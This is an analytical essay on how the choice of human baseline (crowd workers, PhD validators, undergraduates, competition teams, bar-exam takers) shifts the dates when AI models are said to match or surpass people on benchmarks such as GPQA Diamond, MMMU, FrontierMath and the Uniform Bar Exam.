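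The main objection is that crowd workers are not a random sample of adults. LeGris and colleagues' workers were between 18 and 77 years old, but all of them had signed up to do small jobs online. The researchers warn that the average describes such workers at a given rate of pay and could change with different pay, time pressure or recruitment. They think a more durable test is whether any person can solve a puzzle. That test is a good way to check that a puzzle is fair, and it is the best argument for ARC Prize's two-person rule, but it doesn't show how well a typical person would do.

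The choice of sample matters more for some tests than for others. Among the ARC-AGI-2 testers, Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's scores and their occupation, technical experience or mathematical background. A sample with too many programmers would therefore distort the results little on these puzzles, though it could badly distort those on a test of specialist knowledge. The finding doesn't cover people who would never sign up. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize recruited people with a range of ages, incomes and education, but all were willing to spend 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco for about $130.

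## What is expert level on GPQA Diamond?

A benchmark of graduate-level science needs specialists rather than crowd workers as its reference group. The best-known benchmark of this kind is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions, each with four options.

Validators then answered the questions to check them before release. The expert validators had a PhD in the question's field or were working towards one, and the non-expert validators had the same level of education in a different field. The questions are called "Google-proof" because the non-experts got about two-thirds of their answers wrong, even though they could search the web freely and, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), spent an average of over 30 minutes on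 each question.

GPQA Diamond is a 198-question subset of GPQA, and most developers report their models' scores on it instead of on the full set. Vals AI, a company that tests models, says on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard that questions qualified for the subset if the expert validators answered them correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did.

### Six human scores

At least six human scores for GPQA are in circulation:

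| Who answered | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert validators | Wider set | 65% |
| Expert validators, discounting mistakes they later recognised | Wider set | 74% |
| Expert validators | Diamond | 81.2% |
| PhD experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | 69.7% |
| Non-expert validators | Wider set | 34% |
| Non-expert validators | Diamond | 21.9% |

The three Diamond scores come from General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's table of baselines. The table labels both expert groups "domain experts", although their scores differ by more than 11 points.

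Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark* says the 74% figure discounts "identified mistakes", while *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* says it discounts questions the experts identified as flawed. The figure therefore estimates how the experts would have scored either with more care, if the mistakes were their own, or on a test without the flawed questions. Either way, the experts got an allowance that models don't get, since a model loses the point even for a mistake it would notice on a second look.

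Another leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, gives Diamond scores of 65% for PhD experts and 34% for non-experts, but both numbers come from the wider set of questions. In a post about a newer science benchmark, OpenAI gives the expert baseline for GPQA as 70%, presumably its own panel's score rounded up. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, from March 2024, puts experts between 60% and 80% on Diamond. That range reflects the uncertainty, but it is too wide to establish when AI passed expert level.

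### Why the validators' Diamond scores are skewed

The validators' answers decided which questions went into Diamond, so their scores on it are partly a product of the selection. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose experts have an 80% chance of getting each question right in one half of a test and a 50% chance in the other half, for an average of 65%. Two experts answer everything, and the designers keep only the questions that both got right. This keeps 64% of the easier half and 25% of the harder half. The two experts now score 100%, because the designers threw out every question that either of them missed. A new expert who takes the shortened test would score

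(0.64 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5) / (0.64 + 0.25) ≈ 72%.

The original experts' score rose by 35 points. Only 7 of those points come from the questions being easier for experts in general, and the other 28 come from discarding the questions these two people happened to get wrong.

The rule for selecting Diamond questions can't have been quite so strict, or the expert validators would have scored 100% there too. They scored 81.2%, which, with two experts per question, means that about 75 of their 396 answers were wrong. Anthropic describes Diamond as the questions on which experts "agreed on the solution", which could include questions where an expert chose the wrong option and later accepted the right one. A looser rule still inflates the experts' score, but by less.

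For non-experts the selection works in the opposite direction. Suppose each of them has a 34% chance of getting any question right. The chance that all three miss a question is 0.66³, or about 29%, and the chance that exactly one gets it right is 3 × 0.34 × 0.66², or about 44%. Diamond keeps only these two kinds of question, so the non-experts' average score on the questions it keeps is

(1/3) × 0.44 / (0.29 + 0.44) ≈ 20%.

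The actual figure is 21.9%. Selection alone could therefore explain the whole drop from 34%, even if Diamond's questions were no harder for non-experts than the rest. A new group of non-experts might well score above 30% on Diamond, but the Policy Lab's table doesn't include one.

Random guessing would score 25% on average, which is higher than the non-experts' 21.9%, so a crossing date for that baseline would be meaningless. The crossing date for the 34% baseline is meaningful, but it is earlier than the benchmark. Claude 2, from July 2023, scores 35% on Diamond in Epoch AI's tests. GPT-4 scored between 36% and 39%, depending on the prompt, in the results published with GPQA.

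### OpenAI's fresh panel

OpenAI avoided the selection effect by recruiting experts with PhDs to answer the finished Diamond set. They scored 69.7%, between the validators' 65% on the wider set and 81.2% on Diamond. If the new experts were as able and as careful as the validators, about 5 of the 16 points between the validators' two scores come from Diamond's questions being easier for experts, and the rest come from selection.

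It is hard to judge whether they were. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many experts took part, what they were paid, how long they had, whether they could search the web, or whether each person answered only questions in their own field. If some chemists also answered physics questions, 69.7% understates specialists' accuracy in their own fields. The validators had a reason to work carefully, since checking the questions was their job, while experts recruited for comparison may have cared less about each answer.

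The score exactly matches 138 correct answers out of 198, so each question may have received only one answer. If so, the margin of error for a test of this length is about 6 points, which covers both 65% and 74% but not 81.2%.

### When models passed the experts

For each expert baseline, the table shows when AI first passed it under two sets of conditions, using the developers' own scores. The first allows multiple attempts and unreleased models, and the second allows only one attempt by a publicly available model.

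| Expert baseline | Multiple attempts and unreleased models allowed | One attempt, publicly available model |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (67.2%) | September 2024, o1-preview (73.3%) |
| 69.7% | September 2024, o1-preview (78.3%) | September 2024, o1-preview (73.3%) |
| 74% | September 2024, o1-preview (78.3%) | December 2024, o1 (77.3%) |
| 81.2% | December 2024, o3 preview (87.7%) | March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro (84.0%) |

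Raising the baseline from 65% to 81.2% delays the date by about six months in each column. At the benchmark's average pace of 26 points a year, models would have taken a little over seven months to gain those 16 points. The choice of "expert" affects the date less here than the choice of student does on MATH, because models were improving quickly when they reached the expert range.

The date when Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 65% baseline depends on whether a single answer or the most common of 32 answers is scored. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the original version scored 59.4% by the first method and 67.2% by the second. The upgraded version, released in October 2024, almost six weeks after o1-preview, scored 65.0% with a single answer, according to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*.

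Voting matters less for o1. OpenAI reported 77.3% for one attempt and 78.0% for the most common answer among 64 attempts. It called o1 the first model to surpass human experts on Diamond, which is correct if the experts are OpenAI's own panel. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed the 65% baseline three months earlier, if voting counts. o1 never reached the validators' 81.2%, and the more expensive o1 pro mode reached 79%, according to *o1 Turns Pro*.

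The 74% date is the least certain. With one attempt, o1-preview missed that baseline by less than a percentage point, so the first model to reach it would be the full version of o1, released in December. But Vals AI measured only 73.2% in its own test of o1, two correct answers short. If that result is right, the date moves to early 2025, when OpenAI released o3-mini, which Vals AI scored at 75.5%.

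If expert level is 81.2%, the earliest date for AI passing it is 20 December 2024, when OpenAI presented o3. Willison's *Live blog* (2024) recorded a chart from the presentation that showed o3 at 87.7%. The chart also showed o1 at 78.0%, its score with 64 attempts, so the o3 figure may come from voting too. OpenAI didn't release o3 to the public until 16 April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), and Beebom reported that the released version scored 83.3%.

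Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks earlier. Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, said that it led on GPQA without majority voting, and R&D World gave its single-attempt score as 84.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, had reached 84.8%, but only with multiple attempts. Vals AI's result for Gemini 2.5 Pro was again lower than the developer's, at 80.8%. That is equivalent to 160 correct answers, one too few to pass the validators' 81.2%. By Vals AI's scores, o3 was therefore the first model to pass the validators, in April.

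Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores with its own results for eight models, one per developer. The reported score was higher for six, but by no more than 2.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch AI also found no evidence that developers had used voting to inflate their scores. Such disagreements therefore don't show that developers exaggerate. When a model scores within a point or two of the baseline, small differences in prompts and settings are enough to change the date when AI is said to pass it.

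### After the crossing

By September 2026 the best models were far above every human score. Vals AI's list of 1 September ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol second at 95.2%. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, released that month. That score is 15 points above the validators' and almost 27 above that of OpenAI's panel.

It is unclear how many of the remaining 4 or 5 points a better model could gain, because *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an estimate that 74% to 100% of the answers in Diamond's answer key are correct. Epoch AI had already called the benchmark clearly saturated in May. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it among its legacy tests.

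The choice of baseline still matters for weaker models. Of the 138 entries on Vals AI's list, some of which are the same model with different settings, 65 score above 81.2% and 96 score above 69.7%. Whether the 31 entries between those baselines perform at expert level depends on which experts we mean. One of them is Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning, at 76.3%. Anthropic released that model in August 2025, months after other developers' models had passed both baselines.

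### Physicists, chemists and biologists

A single overall score also doesn't show the large differences between fields. OpenAI published single-attempt scores for each field. Weighting these by the number of questions per field in the table reproduces OpenAI's overall scores.

| Field | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
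| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| All | 198 | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

In September 2024, o1 scored well above all four expert baselines in physics. In chemistry it scored below all four, though only just below the 65% baseline. The announcement that o1 had surpassed PhD experts therefore depended on its physics score. In biology it scored half a point below the overall score of OpenAI's panel, but that difference means very little because a single biology question is worth more than 5 points.

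These comparisons set a model's score in one field against people's scores across all three, because OpenAI didn't publish its panel's results by field. If chemists find Diamond's chemistry questions easier than physicists find its physics questions, o1 was further behind the chemists than the table suggests, and further ahead of the physicists. The human scores for each field would show whether this is the case, and OpenAI could have reported them without further testing if it recorded who answered what.

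Overall scores do set a latest possible date for chemistry. A model that scores 87.7% gets about 24 of the 198 questions wrong. Even if all of those errors are in chemistry, it answered almost 74% of the 93 chemistry questions correctly. So o3 must have passed 69.7% in chemistry by December 2024, if we count the preview. If we count only publicly available models, the latest possible date is July 2025, based on the 87% that Epoch AI lists for Grok 4.

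By the same reasoning, a model must have passed 81.2% in chemistry if its overall score is a little over 91%. Gemini 3 Pro reached that in November 2025, with 91.7% on Vals AI's list. The real dates could be earlier, since a model's errors are unlikely to all be in one subject. In physics, o1-preview had already passed 81.2% in September 2024, so models may have reached "expert level" in the two sciences up to 14 months apart on the same test.

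### What each baseline is good for

The 65% and 74% figures indicate how difficult and how clear the wider set of questions is for specialists, including whether a second expert can arrive at the answers independently. They aren't comparable with a Diamond score, because the experts answered a different mix of questions. A model's score on the wider set could fairly be compared with 65%, but comparing it with 74% would require discounting mistakes the model recognises afterwards, as was done for the experts.

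The validators' 81.2% is a quality-control measure of how often specialists chose the keyed answer on the questions kept in Diamond. It probably overstates what a new specialist would score, so a model that beats it has probably beaten typical specialists on these questions. This makes it a useful threshold for anyone who would rather be late than wrong in saying that AI has passed experts. By this threshold, March or April 2025 is a reasonable latest date for AI passing typical specialists on Diamond.

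OpenAI's 69.7% is the best available number for directly comparing models with PhD-level scientists on Diamond, despite the missing details. OpenAI's experts answered the same questions as the models, and their answers didn't affect which questions were included. By this baseline, models passed expert level in September 2024, whether or not results that use voting are counted. That date would be much more secure with a second panel of similar experts and published figures for how many took part, what they were paid and how long they spent.

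The non-expert scores instead measure whether a capable person with a search engine can find the answers. The 34% on the wider set suggests that they mostly can't. The designers chose the Diamond questions partly because non-experts had failed them, so the lower score of 22% on Diamond isn't stronger evidence of this.

These baselines show little about scientific work outside the test. OpenAI acknowledged this when it announced o1's result, writing that the result doesn't make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only "more proficient in solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". The test's problems are short, have one correct option among four and need no experiments, and few problems in a scientist's job are like that.

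The phrase "a PhD" is also misleading because it understates how demanding the expert baseline is. The expert validators answered questions in their own fields, so their combined score is that of a team with a specialist for each subject. No individual is likely to match it across all of Diamond. A physicist who scored 70% on the physics questions and the non-experts' 34% on everything else would average just under 50%. By the same calculation, a chemist would average about 51%, and a biologist, with only 19 questions in their own field, about 37%.

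By that standard, models matched a single scientist well before any of the dates in the crossing table. Claude 3 Opus scored 50.4% on Diamond in March 2024, a figure Anthropic averaged over ten runs because individual runs varied so much. Anthropic judged the model somewhat below domain experts, which was true of experts answering only questions in their own field. A lone physicist or chemist answering all 198 questions would probably have scored about the same as the model, and a lone biologist would probably have scored lower.

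## Should the bar be the typical expert, the best one or the whole group?

Researchers who test a panel of experts can set the human baseline at the typical member's score, the best member's score or the share of questions that at least one member got right. Two benchmarks, MMMU (college-level questions with images) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), have published more than one kind of human score. On both, AI passed the lowest of these scores about a year or more before it passed the highest.

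### Three students per subject

For *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues collected 11,550 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. They asked 90 college seniors, three per subject, to answer 30 questions each in their own subject. The students could consult their textbooks but not the internet. The paper calls these undergraduates experts, whereas GPQA's expert validators had PhDs or were working towards them.

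The worst experts scored 76.2%, the "medium" ones 82.6% and the best 88.6%. These scores cover all 900 questions, and no student answered more than 30, so each must combine 30 students, presumably the lowest, middle and highest scorers in each subject. The "best expert" is then a team of 30 people, and nobody could expect a single student to match its score across art theory, pharmacy and electronics.

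On MMMU, AI passed the worst students in September 2024, when OpenAI reported a score of 78.2% for o1 and called it the first model to be "competitive with human experts" on the benchmark. In early 2025, Vals AI's *MMMU Benchmark* also put o1 just above the worst students, but concluded that even the top models "remain well below human expert performance". The two companies agreed about o1's score, but OpenAI's description fits a comparison with the worst students, while Vals AI's fits a comparison with the best.

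AI passed the middle students' score on MMMU in April 2025, when OpenAI's *Thinking with images* reported a new best result of 82.9% for o3, about three questions in 900 above the students' score. The date when models passed the best students' 88.6% is harder to establish, but they had almost certainly done so by September 2026, judging by their scores on a harder version of the test.

Some people quote only one of the three figures. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey from October 2025, puts human expert performance on MMMU at about 90%, close to the best students' score. Readers would conclude that AI had not yet matched the experts, although o3 had passed the middle-scoring ones six months earlier.

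### How good is the best of three?

Luck could account for much of the gap between the worst and best students. If someone has an 82.5% chance of getting each question right, their scores on 30-question tests will average 82.5%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. Among three such people, the highest and lowest scores will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above and below that mean. If the three students in each subject were equally good, we would therefore expect average scores of about 76.6%, 82.5% and 88.4%, which are close to the published figures of 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6%.

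This calculation treats all questions as equally hard. If students mostly miss the same hard questions, luck matters less and more of the published gap reflects real differences in ability. The top scorers would still probably score below 88.6% on a second set of questions. If their scores fell to the middle figure, the date when AI passed the best students would be April 2025 instead of some time up to September 2026.

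On average, the best of three people chosen at random outscores only 75% of the population they come from, because the best of n people outscores n/(n + 1) of it. Yue and colleagues wanted to track progress towards AI that reaches "at least 90th percentile of skilled adults", a threshold they took from an earlier proposal for defining levels of AI. They caution that an MMMU score doesn't translate directly into such a percentile. They would have needed nine students per subject for the best one to be at the 90th percentile on average.

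### Human scores from one test, model scores from another

A year after MMMU, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) released a harder version, *MMMU-Pro*. They gave four text-only models the questions without the images and removed any question that at least three models could usually answer. They also raised the number of answer options from four to ten and added a second format in which the whole question appears inside a screenshot or photo.

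The human scores for MMMU-Pro are estimates based on the students' old answers to 577 questions kept from the original set, not on a new test. The middle students had got 474 of these right, or 82.1%. They had written no working for 45 questions, and 12 of those answers were correct. The estimate treats all 45 answers as guesses and credits only 4 of them, about what guessing among ten options would give. This leaves 466 correct answers, or 80.8%.

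The method could underestimate or overestimate human scores. A student who wrote nothing down may still have known the answer, and a student who wrote out a solution might have chosen one of the six new wrong options. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that relying on estimates may bias the human figures.

Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) reports models' scores on the new questions in the four-option format, but compares them with the students' range on the original MMMU, 76.2% to 88.6%. The table shows how the dates on Vals AI's list change with the human figures:

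| Students | MMMU | MMMU-Pro, four options | First model to pass both | MMMU-Pro, ten options | First model to pass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 76.2% | 75.4% | o1, December 2024 (77.4%) | 73.0% | o1, December 2024 (77.4%) |
| Middle | 82.6% | 82.1% | GPT-5.1, November 2025 (83.2%) | 80.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 (81.3%) |
| Best | 88.6% | 88.6% | Between February and September 2026 | 85.4% | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (87.5%) |

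Vals AI's mismatch is harmless, because the estimates for the four-option format are within a point of the original scores and give the same dates. The ten-option estimates are the official human baseline for MMMU-Pro, so someone correcting the mismatch might well use those. That would be a mistake, because the models on this list had only four options, and it would make the middle students' date eight months earlier. The number of options affects models' scores much more than the estimates suggest it affects people's. GPT-4o dropped from 64.7% with four options to 54.0% with ten, while the human estimates drop by 1.3 to 3.2 points.

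The date when AI passed the best students is uncertain even with the right figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.2% in February 2026, and Vals AI puts the standard error of its scores at about one point. Claude Fable 5.1 led the list on 1 September with 90.6%.

These results also set a latest date for when a model passed 88.6% on the original MMMU. All 22 models in the MMMU-Pro paper scored lower on the new questions than on the old ones, even with four options. A model that passes 88.6% on the new questions has therefore almost certainly passed it on the old ones. Gemini 3 Pro may already have reached that score on the old questions in November 2025.

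Models pass the middle students about seven months later on the harder questions, in November 2025 instead of April. The human score barely changed between the two versions, because the questions removed for being easy for models were no easier than the rest for people. Selecting questions therefore lowered the models' scores on MMMU-Pro, whereas on GPQA Diamond it raised the expert validators' scores.

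### Eight teams and 23 problems

When Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced the FrontierMath benchmark in *FrontierMath* (2024), they set a very high bar by inviting readers to compare models with "the collective mathematics community". By that standard the human score is nominally 100%, since a mathematician supplied the answer to every problem.

Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later measured what smaller groups could do. It invited about 40 people to a competition at MIT, including both undergraduates with outstanding competition records and specialists with graduate training. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the web and write code, but not use generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, attempted the same problems.

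| Who solved it | Share of the 23 problems |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| o4-mini | 22% |
| Best teams | About 26% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% |

The model o4-mini solved five problems, the best teams about six, and all the teams together eight. Because there were so few problems, the 95% Wilson interval for the model's score is wide, from about 10% to 42%, and covers every human figure in the table. Epoch AI's author therefore judged the model and the average team roughly equal.

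The 35% counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, so people had eight chances at each problem and the model had one. AI researchers call the equivalent measure for models pass@8. Extra attempts help models too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that on Tier 4, a separate set of even harder FrontierMath problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but eight (17%) across both runs combined.

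Combining the results of eight teams helps more when the teams solve different problems. If each team had a 19% chance on every problem, independently of the others, the eight teams together would have solved about 81% of them. They actually solved only eight of the 23 problems, or 35%, because they mostly solved the same ones. They produced about 35 correct solutions to those eight problems, so on average, more than half the teams solved each one.

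There is still a good argument for counting any team's success. Sixteen of the problems came from four specialised fields: topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. No team had an expert in all four, so the 19% average partly reflects missing expertise. The 35% figure corrects for this, but it also includes extra attempts at problems where several teams had the right expert. Epoch AI therefore put human performance on these problems between the two, at about 20% to 30%.

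The format probably held people back in other ways. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, but these teams had less than an hour of one person's time per problem. They were also competing for points and prize money. Teams earned two points for each specialised problem, one for each general problem and a bonus for each field covered, so a team that wanted to win would not necessarily try to solve as many problems as possible.

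### From 23 problems to the full benchmark

The human scores can't be compared directly with models' usual FrontierMath results because the competition problems were harder on average than the full benchmark's. About 70% of the competition problems were from Tier 3, the research-level tier, compared with 40% of the benchmark. Epoch AI tried to correct for this by weighting the score on each tier by that tier's share of the benchmark. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the any-team score to 52%.

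The analyst doubted the result, with good reason. The same correction predicts that o4-mini would score about 37% on the full benchmark, but it scored 19%, probably because the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than most in those tiers. There were also very few of them. Tier 2 makes up 40% of the benchmark but contributed only three problems to the competition, so each one is worth 13 points of the reweighted score.

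The correction roughly doubled o4-mini's score, so it may have done the same for people. Halving the reweighted figures would put the average team at about 15% on the full benchmark and the any-team score at about 26%. This is a rough guess, because people and models may not find the same problems easy. The teams would probably score even lower on the full benchmark, because Epoch AI chose the competition problems to suit their backgrounds.

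The author nevertheless considered 30% to 50% the most informative range for human performance on the full benchmark, and expected AI to pass it clearly by the end of 2025. The published figures give these dates:

| Human figure | Score | When models reached it on the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team, competition problems | 19% | April 2025 (o4-mini, 19%) |
| Average team, reweighted | 30% | By November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, about 38%) |
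| At least one team, competition problems | 35% | By November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, about 38%) |
| At least one team, reweighted | 52% | Between March and September 2026 |

The forecast was right about the bottom of the range and slightly early about the top. LLM Stats (2026) lists 47.6% for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. If the halved estimates are more accurate, o4-mini had already comfortably passed the average team in April 2025.

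FrontierMath scores from before and after June 2026 are not directly comparable, because that month Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tiers 1 to 3, it corrected 123 problems and removed five. The human scores come from the old version, and the answers to any competition problem that needed correcting would have to be marked again.

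By late 2026 the best models were ahead whichever of these human figures was used. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems in the hardest tier, 41 of them private. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that tier, equivalent to 40 of the 41. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Nobody has published a team score for Tier 4, but a model that solves nearly all of it must be well above 52% on the easier tiers.

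"Every problem at least once" is the AI equivalent of the any-team score. It pools all runs of all models, so it is 100% even though GPT-6 Astra's own score is slightly lower.

### Which statistic for which claim?

A company that wants to know whether a model could do an employee's work should compare it with a typical employee. The mean score is suitable because it estimates what the company would lose on average by replacing someone, and it doesn't rise just because researchers test more people. But it can mislead if the group is very mixed. An average over teams of undergraduates and specialists is a poor measure of either, so a company that employs only specialists needs the specialists' score.

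Under the proposal that Yue and colleagues drew on, machines start to substitute for human labour only when they reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults. That bar seems too strict for judging whether a model matches the person now doing the job. It makes more sense as a safety margin, because a test covers only part of most jobs and a model may do worse on the rest.

The best human score is the right comparison for a claim that AI has gone beyond human ability, since one person who still beats the model refutes it. But the best score rises with the size of the sample. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three averages about 68%, the best of 30 about 80% and the best of 300 about 89%. If AI scores on a benchmark are improving slowly, researchers could delay the crossing date by years by recruiting more people of the same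 kind.

Choosing the top scorer also means choosing someone who was probably lucky, which led ARC Prize to switch its baseline from the second-best player to the median. A study that aims to measure the limit of human skill should recruit people with a record of excellence, give them plenty of time, and test the top scorers again on new questions. The study behind MMMU's 88.6% did none of these things, so the figure is better read as the score of good students who were probably also lucky.

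A group score is more relevant to questions about what a university, a company or a government could achieve without AI. Institutions can give each problem to the person best qualified to solve it, and the any-team figure imitates this. Unlike a majority vote of crowd workers, it gives full credit for a solution that only one team found. A real institution would have no answer key, so it would have to identify that solution itself, which is easier for a mathematical proof than for a multiple-choice answer. But members of an institution can work together for months, and might solve problems that eight separate teams could not solve in an afternoon. Forecasting research uses another group score, the median of many people's forecasts.

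The largest possible comparison group is all of humanity. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. Humanity's score at that date was zero by definition, so a model that solves even one has done something no person had done. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) on a budget of $300 per problem, and the other four models solved none. A score of 3% on these problems is stronger evidence of surpassing what people have achieved than 90% on MMMU, although mathematicians may settle more of the conjectures later.

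### What STREAM asks evaluators to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lets evaluators use the best expert's score or a combined group score instead of the mean, as long as they justify the choice. To get full credit, they must also report the uncertainty in the human score and disclose important differences between the human and AI tests, such as people answering only questions in their own field. The report on the model should include all of this, even if someone else collected the human scores.

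Under the standard, evaluators should also use the same measures for people and models wherever possible. According to the standard, the mean and the maximum are likely to be the most informative measures for models in most cases. The mean describes typical behaviour, while the maximum matters because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. Evaluators should then report a model's mean result next to the human mean, and its best result next to the best human result.

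STREAM doesn't cover mathematics or college exams, but the same rule would help there. It would mean comparing o4-mini's single attempt with the average team's 19%, and using the 35% only for a model that also had eight attempts at each problem. OpenAI would have had to specify in its announcement about o1 and MMMU that the "human experts" were the lowest-scoring of three undergraduates in each subject.

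## What does a percentile among exam takers show?

A model's percentile on a test is the share of a reference group that scored below it. This compares the model with everyone in the group, rather than only with typical people or the best ones. Somebody still has to choose the group, and the same score can have a different percentile in each one.

The best-known case is GPT-4's result on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. When OpenAI launched the model in March 2023, it reported a score of 298 out of 400, in the top 10% of test takers. That score falls at the 90th, 68th, 62nd or 45th percentile, depending on which group of test takers it is compared with.

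The exam takes 12 hours over two days. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two longer tasks based on a file of legal documents. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues gave it to GPT-4 and report a final total of 297 in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024), with 157 points for multiple choice and 140 for writing. That total is one point below OpenAI's figure. Pass marks range from 260 to 273, and most states that use the exam pass anyone with 270. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released four months before GPT-4, scored 213.

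### Where the 90th percentile came from

The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gives no source for the top 10%. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found the likely origin in a footnote to an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on its February 2019 chart.

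Most law graduates take the bar exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The median February score on the Illinois charts is about 264, compared with 282 in July. GPT-4 therefore outscored 90% of a group in which most people had already failed at least once. Its score is at about the 68th percentile on the July chart.

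Even July candidates include people on a second or third try. Nationally, these repeat takers make up about 23% of the total and score 16 points lower than first-time takers on the multiple-choice half. Martínez wanted to leave them out, but nobody publishes first-time takers' scores separately, so he had to estimate their distribution.

### First-time takers and people who passed

Martínez assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution, a bell curve defined by its mean and standard deviation. First-time takers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, according to official figures. Examiners scale the written half to match, so he doubled this to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. He calculated the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and the share of first-time takers who score below it. His published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points.

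GPT-4's 298 is then 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean, and about 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point. To compare GPT-4 with newly qualified lawyers, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, which is about 31% of first-time takers. The percentile among the rest is

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%.

His abstract gives 48% instead. His comparison of scores and percentiles lists 48% for a score of 300, so he may have rounded 298 up.

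| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The estimates for the whole exam don't depend much on the standard deviation. If it were 30 points instead of 35, GPT-4 would be at the 64th percentile of first-time takers and just under the 50th of those who passed. If it were 40, the figures would be the 60th and the 41st.

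The 15th-percentile estimate for written work is less reliable. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. He admits this is implausible, since a candidate can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers. Some new lawyers therefore scored below 135 on the written half. If the correlation between scores on the two halves were 0.75, for example, GPT-4 would be at about the 19th percentile for written work, which is still very low.

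People easily lose track of a percentile's reference group when they repeat the figure. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* says the 48th and 15th percentiles compare GPT-4 with first-time takers, but both compare it with people who passed. In the same article, Martínez calls first-time takers the most accurate comparison group, but he prefers people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer.

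That seems right, but even the scores of people who passed are an imperfect measure of how well lawyers can do at their best. Martínez points out that candidates gain little professionally from points above the pass mark. Someone who prepared just enough to be safe may have been capable of a much higher score. This is less likely on an exam that selective universities use to rank applicants.

### The reply, and the doubts about the essays

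In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and Bommarito defended the 90th percentile as conservative, because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which they thought had set law students back. But the July chart that Martínez used, from 2018, also predates the pandemic and still gives the 68th percentile. Neither argument is a reason to compare GPT-4 with February candidates. The final version of Katz and colleagues' paper leaves the 90th percentile out of its main text and emphasises that GPT-4 passed.

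Martínez also doubts the score itself. He repeated the multiple-choice half and got almost the same accuracy (75.6% compared with 75.7%), but he questions the marking of the written half, which depends on human judgement. Two of the original paper's authors, a law professor and a practising lawyer, marked it by comparing GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from real candidates, which Maryland had published without stating their marks. Official graders train for the task, use a detailed marking guide and first mark 30 practice essays blind to make sure they agree with one another.

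Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce the official grading process. They argued over each score, tried to err on the low side and showed samples to other lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded theirs. These precautions make a large error unlikely, and GPT-4 would have needed to lose 28 points to fall below the usual pass mark. But a smaller error would change the percentiles. If official graders had given the written work nine points less, that work would have ranked at the 24th percentile of first-time takers instead of the 42nd. GPT-4's total would have been 289, barely above the first-time average.

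### When did AI pass the median new lawyer?

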